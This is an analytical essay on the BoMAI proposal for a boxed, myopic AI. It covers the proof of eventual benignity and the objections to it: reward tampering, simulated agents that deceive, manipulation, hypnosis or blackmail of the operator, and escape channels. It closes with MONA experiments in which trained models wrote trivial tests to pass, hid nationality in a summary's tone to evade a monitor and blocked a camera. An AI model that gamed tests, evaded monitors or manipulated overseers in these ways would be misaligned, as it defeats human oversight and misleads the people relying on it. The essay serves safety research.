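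The argument now depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. Let μ be a perfectly accurate world-model. The assumption is that, for small enough ε, with probability 1, in every episode, any non-benign world-model that is accurate to within ε uses more space than μ. To be accurate to within ε, a model must assign every event, however far in the future, a probability within ε of the true one, given the history so far and the policy in use. This strict condition makes the assumption more plausible because it leaves fewer models that could be counterexamples.

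Intuitively, an accurate model has to represent the room anyway, and representing the outside world's response during the episode takes extra memory. Cohen and colleagues assume this without proving it and offer only preliminary evidence.

### The proof of eventual benignity

**Lemma 4.** For any policy, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some time onward the most probable world-model uses no more space than μ.

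A world-model is heavy if it uses more space than μ. There are infinitely many heavy models, so even if each had only a tiny chance of becoming the most probable, the chances might add up. The proof therefore combines them into one model, a weighted average with all their prior weight. Let R be that weight divided by the prior weight of μ. If any heavy model is the most probable, the combined model must have at least as much posterior weight as μ. Since it started with only R times the weight of μ, it must have assigned the record at least 1/R times the probability μ did.

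Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, bounds the probability of this. If P is the true model and Q is any rival, the probability that Q's likelihood for the record is at least c times P's infinitely often is at most 1/c. The ratio of Q's likelihood to P's behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair at best, and who therefore has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up with a thousand coins. So the probability that heavy models keep ranking highest is at most R.

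It remains to show that R goes to zero as β does. Each heavy model contributes a term to R with a factor of β raised to the model's extra space. That exponent is positive, so each term goes to zero. The sum does too, because it is finite at β = 1/2 and every term shrinks as β decreases from there.

(The published proof also includes a false statement that does no damage. Cohen and colleagues write that if a model that isn't heavy is the most probable, it stays so after the heavy ones are combined. But if it has 40% of the weight and two heavy models have 30% each, the combination has 60%. The proof needs only the opposite direction, which is correct.)

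**Theorem 5 (Eventual Benignity).** As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI's most probable world-model is benign in every episode after some point.

The proof combines three facts:

1. With probability 1, the most probable world-model is eventually accurate to within ε and stays so. This is the main theorem of Hutter's paper.
2. With probability 1, every non-benign model that is this accurate uses more space than μ. This is the Space Requirements Assumption.
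3. With a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0, the most probable world-model eventually never uses more space than μ. This is Lemma 4.

Suppose all three hold, and consider any episode late enough that both the accuracy and the space limit apply. If the most probable model were non-benign, it would be accurate and would therefore use more space than μ. That contradicts the space limit, so the most probable model must be benign. Since the first two facts have probability 1, the theorem holds with at least the probability in Lemma 4. Lemma 4 has to cover every policy at once because changing β also changes how BoMAI behaves, and therefore the record it learns from.

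BoMAI becomes unambitious in the sense that it plans with a benign model, which predicts no increase in reward from influencing the outside world.

### No date and no rate

For any fixed β, the theorem leaves some probability that BoMAI never settles on benign models. A designer can get that probability below one in a million by choosing a small enough β, but can't calculate how small β must be without an upper limit on the size of the true model.

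The theorem also doesn't give an episode by which the model will be benign, but the space limit isn't the reason. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the same bound of 1/c on the chance that the gambler's fortune *ever* reaches c. So with probability at least 1 − R, no heavy model is the most probable in any episode, even the first, which is more than Cohen and colleagues state.

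There is no date because nobody can say when the model becomes accurate enough. Hutter gives a simple example with two hypotheses, that a sequence is all ones or that it is n ones followed by zeros forever. If the second is true but the learner favours the first, it takes n steps to find out, and n can be arbitrarily large. So no bound that depends only on the hypotheses' prior weights can cover every such case.

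Hutter reports a bound for predictions that look a fixed number of steps ahead. For h steps, the expected errors over all time add up to at most 21 · h divided by the prior weight of the truth. Like the bound in Theorem 1, it is enormous if the truth starts with a tiny weight, and it doesn't determine when the errors occur. It also doesn't apply to Theorem 5, because the Space Requirements Assumption concerns models that are accurate about the entire future.

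## Where the guarantee can fail: the memory assumption, the early episodes and the operator

Theorem 5 assumes that an accurate world-model needs extra memory within an episode if it isn't benign (the Space Requirements Assumption). Cohen and colleagues offer evidence only for a looser claim, that a larger environment takes more memory to model.

### The evidence from OpenAI Gym

OpenAI Gym is a collection of standard environments for testing reinforcement learners, with tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. In September 2019 Cohen and colleagues went through its public leaderboard. They considered agents that scored above the median and used a neural network, and for each environment they kept the one with the smallest network. The number of values that describe an environment's state stood in for its size. The number of units in the network's widest hidden layer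 (a layer between input and output) stood in for memory. They left out environments where the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of pixels is a poor guide to size. Ten environments remained:

| Environment | Listed state dimension | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
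| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The rank correlation between the two columns, which compares only their order, is about 0.90, where 1 means identical order. But two of the listed dimensions are wrong. In Gym, an observation has 17 values in Walker2d and 111 in Ant. Correcting them lowers the correlation to about 0.85. It also makes Ant by far the largest environment, although its network is only about a fifteenth as wide as BipedalWalkerHardcore's.

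Even a correlation of 0.85 is weak evidence here, partly because the deep Q-network behind the Acrobot entry predicts only how much reward each action will bring. A world-model has to predict what the agent will see next, so the Q-network's width is a poor guide to the memory a world-model would need. People also tend to pick widths by habit (64 appears three times), and the smallest network on a leaderboard may not be the smallest that would work.

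Harder tasks may need wider networks, regardless of the environment's size. BipedalWalker and its Hardcore version have the same state dimension, but the Hardcore version adds obstacles and its network is four times as wide. The two LunarLander tasks differ only in their controls, but one network is twice as wide as the other.

The bigger problem is that none of the ten environments contains another, whereas the assumption compares a model of the room with a model of the same room plus the world outside. Cohen and colleagues say that this kind of comparison is the next step and that they had found no data for it. They offer the Gym figures mostly to show that experiments could provide evidence about the assumption.

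Joe Collman, a commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, raised a theoretical difficulty in 2019, when the corresponding assumption was about computing time. The operator thinks about the future while scoring answers, so even a benign model may have to simulate some of the outside world to predict the scores. A non-benign model could then reuse that simulation without using extra computing time. Cohen replied that the assumption fails only if the simulation is perfectly reusable, which seemed unlikely, but he couldn't find a formal statement that ruled this out.

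The same difficulty applies to memory. An operator's picture of the outside world is far cruder than the world itself, so simulating the world's actual response probably does take extra cells, but how small β must be depends heavily on how many. If a non-benign model's simpler rules give it an advantage of 2^200, a β of 1/1024 is enough to overcome that advantage when the model needs 30 more cells. When it needs only one more, β has to be below 2^(−200). At that setting, a true model that needs 100 more cells than a crude one starts 20,000 bits of evidence behind the crude one.

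### Predictions worked out in advance

The theorem applies only from some unknown episode onward, and much of the 2019 discussion was about what could happen before then. The draft discussed at the time penalised computing time, so objections to it don't automatically apply to the later design.

Paul Christiano found that the time penalty in a draft of the paper would have had no effect for an extremely long time. Suppose that simulating the world takes 10^15 steps per episode and that each step multiplies a model's weight by 0.999. The true model then loses a factor of about e^(10^12). A rival model could instead contain a table of predictions for the first N episodes, covering every possible sequence of actions. The draft's prior penalized only the steps a machine took during episodes and the length of the shortest program that could write the machine out, so it ignored the enormous amount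 of computation needed to fill in the table. That program could be short, because it needed only the laws of physics, an instruction to fill in the table, and N. The true model would outweigh such rivals only once N exceeded every number that a program of about 10^12 bits can produce. Cohen conceded the point and changed the prior.

The current design also lets a machine compute for any length of time between episodes without penalty. But a table of predictions no longer helps, because the machine can't move along its unbounded tape during an episode. It would have to store the table, with an entry for every possible sequence of actions, on the bounded tape. That would take an enormous amount of memory, so the memory penalty deals with this objection.

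### Simulated agents

Wei Dai won the largest of Cohen's prizes, $120, for suggesting that the best short predictor might be a simulated agent with its own aims. A full physical simulation of the operator would be very slow, and a fast approximation might require a long program. A much shorter program could specify an intelligent agent, or a simple world in which one evolves. If that agent worked out that its outputs were steering BoMAI, it would have a reason to invent the fast approximation itself and predict accurately until it saw a chance to mislead BoMAI into manipulating the operator. Dai compared the problem to programming a robot stranded on a planet without technology to reach another star. The shortest such program is probably a general intelligence, because a list of solutions to every problem along the way would be much longer.

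Cohen replied that such an agent has to run a good prediction method and also plan its betrayal, so it must be slower than the prediction method alone. He was 97% confident that running a method inside a simulated world would at least double its running time. He also expected good prediction methods to have short descriptions of their own. Because BoMAI plans with a single model, several simulated agents couldn't combine their weight, as they could if BoMAI averaged over its models. Christiano thought that a machine with the innermost loop of the calculation built in could avoid nearly all of the slowdown. Cohen put the chance that simulated agents would dominate the draft's prior at about one in five, which he called very high.

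The argument about speed doesn't help the current design, because its prior doesn't penalise computation time. A simulated agent could do all its thinking between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised either. It could study the record, improve its predictor and decide whether to deceive BoMAI in the next episode, then load only a compact predictor onto the bounded tape. During the episode, it would need no more cells than an honest model with the same predictor. The prior still penalises machines with more internal states, which favours a machine that finds good predictors without an agent inside it, if that machine is simpler. Cohen thought it would be, Dai doubted it, and the new prior doesn't resolve their disagreement.

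Theorem 5 does exclude some of these models in the end. A model that is likely to make false predictions later about what BoMAI will see isn't accurate about the entire future, so it can't remain the most probable model forever. But it loses weight only after events have contradicted it, and by then BoMAI has acted on the false prediction. Christiano noted that the theorem is consistent with any finite number of such incidents. Dai asked how long it would take for BoMAI to become benign, and Cohen had no bound to offer. (Another commenter asked how BoMAI would avoid running simulations full of suffering. Cohen answered that it wouldn't, and that someone would have to add this feature.)

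### False predictions that nobody tests

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described a model that might never lose weight. It predicts correctly for any action the mentor might take, and for the action for which it predicts the highest reward. For all other actions, it can predict a reward of zero. BoMAI will then choose the action with the highest predicted reward, as long as this action earns at least as much as the mentor's best. The zeros may be false, but BoMAI never tests them because it never takes those actions.

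Cohen replied that a model that picks its favoured action for its effects on the outside world has to simulate those effects, and the draft's assumption ruled out such a model as too slow. He said a model that picks on any other basis is benign. Skipping the simulation for unfavoured actions would not make the first kind of model any faster by the draft's measure, which counted only the computation for actions that BoMAI actually took.

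This reply is weaker under the memory penalty. A machine's bounded tape must be long enough for every sequence of actions that it simulates, including ones BoMAI never takes. A model that outputs "zero" without simulating anything may therefore need a shorter tape than the true model. A simulated agent could also choose its favoured plan between episodes, by forecasting what each plan would do to the outside world. During the episode, the model would then need only enough extra memory to recognise that plan.

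Such a model may even meet the definition of benign. The simulated agent chooses the plan before the episode begins, so the model's rewards don't depend on any outside event that the episode's actions cause, which is all the definition requires. Theorem 5 could then be true even if BoMAI carried out plans that a simulated agent had chosen for their effects on the world. BoMAI itself would still have no motive to cause those effects. There is no particular reason to expect this model to beat simpler ones that take the same shortcut without simulating an agent, but the theorem doesn't seem to exclude it.

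### Whether the limit needs a special prior

Christiano also argued that the result in the limit didn't need any special machinery. Suppose BoMAI favours the stored-reward model and tries to get someone to alter the computer's memory. If the attempt fails, that model has made a false prediction and loses weight. This can happen only finitely many times, so BoMAI eventually stops trying, even without a penalty on time or memory. (The argument takes for granted that the attempts fail.)

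Cohen accepted the logic but wanted a proof that didn't rely on BoMAI trying dangerous things and failing. Christiano doubted that Cohen had one. He said that many other problems resemble memory tampering, and that the theorem rules them out only after enough time has passed.

In the current design, if β is small enough, BoMAI is unlikely to judge a model that uses more memory than the true one to be the most probable, even in the first episode. It therefore doesn't need to learn from failed attempts at tampering to reject such models. But it can still judge a model that uses little memory and isn't yet accurate to be the most probable, and for those models the theorem relies on BoMAI having learned enough.

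Cohen considered letting the mentor run a long initial stretch of episodes. This would give BoMAI time to reject the draft version's tampering models, but BoMAI couldn't learn exactly what its own policy leads to until it started acting. Cohen argued that in the period after this stretch, BoMAI, like a self-driving car, would be dangerous only if it was confused. He couldn't think of a plausible dangerous model for that period, but he said this was weak evidence because he had taken months to notice the tampering problem.

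In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe early on. They say mentor-led episodes can quickly teach it that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems right for most plans. But these episodes don't distinguish the typed-reward model from the stored-reward model, because both predict no reward after the door opens if nobody tampers with the memory.

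### What the operator takes out of the room

Even if its model is benign in the ordinary sense, BoMAI earns reward for convincing the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. Dai gave the example of someone who lists symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, saying so would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards, so BoMAI would answer no. Cohen agreed that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving.

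Another commenter observed that BoMAI would never solve a problem that was harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be fairly hard, and suggested adding a monitor who could set the episode's rewards to zero if anything looked suspicious. The commenter thought this might backfire, because if manipulation becomes harder, a more unusual way out of the room may become the easiest route to reward. Cohen disagreed, arguing that BoMAI has nothing to gain outside as long as the room is secure.

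Dai was more worried about what the operator might believe afterwards. Dai put the chance above 90% that, with long enough episodes and answers, BoMAI's best strategy would be hypnosis or something like it. BoMAI might convince the operator of a world view that implied being very generous to BoMAI, and the operator might then spread that view. Dai feared that bad but extremely persuasive ideas could permanently limit what humanity achieves. Cohen answered that BoMAI would be optimising for the operator's devotion, not for the spread of ideas, and that a catastrophe is unlikely when nothing is aiming at it. This is a fair reason to think the risk is much smaller than with AIXI. It is less reassuring if whatever makes an idea irresistible to one careful operator also makes it irresistible to other people.

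Cohen and colleagues treat deception as a fault that people can correct by trial and error, because it isn't dangerous in itself. If a proposal turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can evaluate the next one, and then ask BoMAI for the best argument that it will fail. Each round should make the team harder to fool. Dai objected that the team would be searching by hand through an exponentially large tree of arguments and counterarguments, which Cohen conceded. Dai also argued that each time the team blocks one form of manipulation and tries again, BoMAI gets another chance to hit on a catastrophic form. If each new form had a 1% chance of being catastrophic, 50 rounds would bring the total risk to about 39%. Cohen didn't accept that the danger was comparable, but trial and error does depend on each trial being safe.

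Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious problem than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards, and it would have no reason to call the threat off. They don't find this extremely dangerous, first because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, and second because a global catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat BoMAI could make. The first reason is weaker than it seems because the operator could carry out BoMAI's plan without knowing it. Doing nothing outside would be safe, but the operator would then make no use of BoMAI's answers.

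Boxed debate, one of the two variants of BoMAI, relies on the theory that exposing a misleading argument is easier than constructing one. Dai pointed out that a losing debater could claim that its opponent was manipulating the judge, who then couldn't safely read the opponent's reply. Cohen suggested that the judge could stop reading the opponent and give the accuser a 25% chance of victory. But a manipulative debater would still win 75% of the time after being exposed. Cohen fell back on requiring the accuser to win the argument in words, which works only if the theory is right. Neither he nor Dai knew how to test the theory without trying it on a person.

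The forecasting variant depends on how the operator's forecasts are scored. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen noted that under a poor scoring rule, the agent might advise the operator to predict that every proposed drug will fail, because most do. The logarithmic score in the journal version penalizes such overconfidence. If a drug works, an operator who gave it a 90% chance scores −0.1, one who gave it 10% scores −2.3, and one who gave it no chance scores minus infinity. The agent could still score well by telling the operator which number to type without explaining why. It also predicts events as if its answers had no effect on them. If it convinced the operator that a bridge would collapse, and the operator had the bridge repaired, the forecast would be wrong.

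The guarantee depends on the room limiting how much information gets out during an episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that information travels only by matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves, and that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction or control the emission of particles that pass through glass. A commenter objected that a superintelligent agent might understand physics better than its designers and find another channel. Cohen replied that this was very unlikely given how little energy a person or a computer in the room could use.

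### Later work on myopic agents

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions myopic AI as one proposal for safer systems, citing Cohen's 2020 work, and suggests that such AI could in principle avoid seeking resources and self-preservation "at least to some degree". It also cites *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an experimental study of short horizons.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of maximising total reward over time, the agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

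r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Any foresight that training rewards therefore has to come from the overseer. Using the same kind of causal diagram as the BoMAI argument, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It can still gain by manipulating the overseer, as BoMAI can with its operator.

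They compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In one, a language model from Google's Gemini 1.5 family wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. They trained the model on this task ten times with each method. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad code would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

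In a loan task, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the tone. This model almost never triggered the monitor. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

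The remaining task took place on a small grid, where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but it didn't learn to do this with a horizon of one step.

These results support the first step of the BoMAI argument, that an agent has no reason to set up gains it isn't trying to maximise. They don't cover the sealed room, the memory penalty, or how an agent chooses between models that fit the same record. MONA's horizon is also much shorter than BoMAI's. BoMAI plans across a whole episode, so it would manipulate its operator over several steps if that increased its reward before the door opened.

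In another experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of a frozen model's decision. The model in training soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary. A short horizon is not enough to prevent this if the reward depends on what happens after the action. MONA's overseer has to avoid basing rewards on such outcomes, whereas BoMAI's sealed room prevents the use of outcomes from outside it.

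MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. It removes only the incentive that training creates to cheat over several steps, so a model could still do so for other reasons. It may reduce performance, because an agent that learns only strategies its overseer can appreciate will miss good ones that nobody understands. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and meant it for later ones whose plans people can no longer evaluate.
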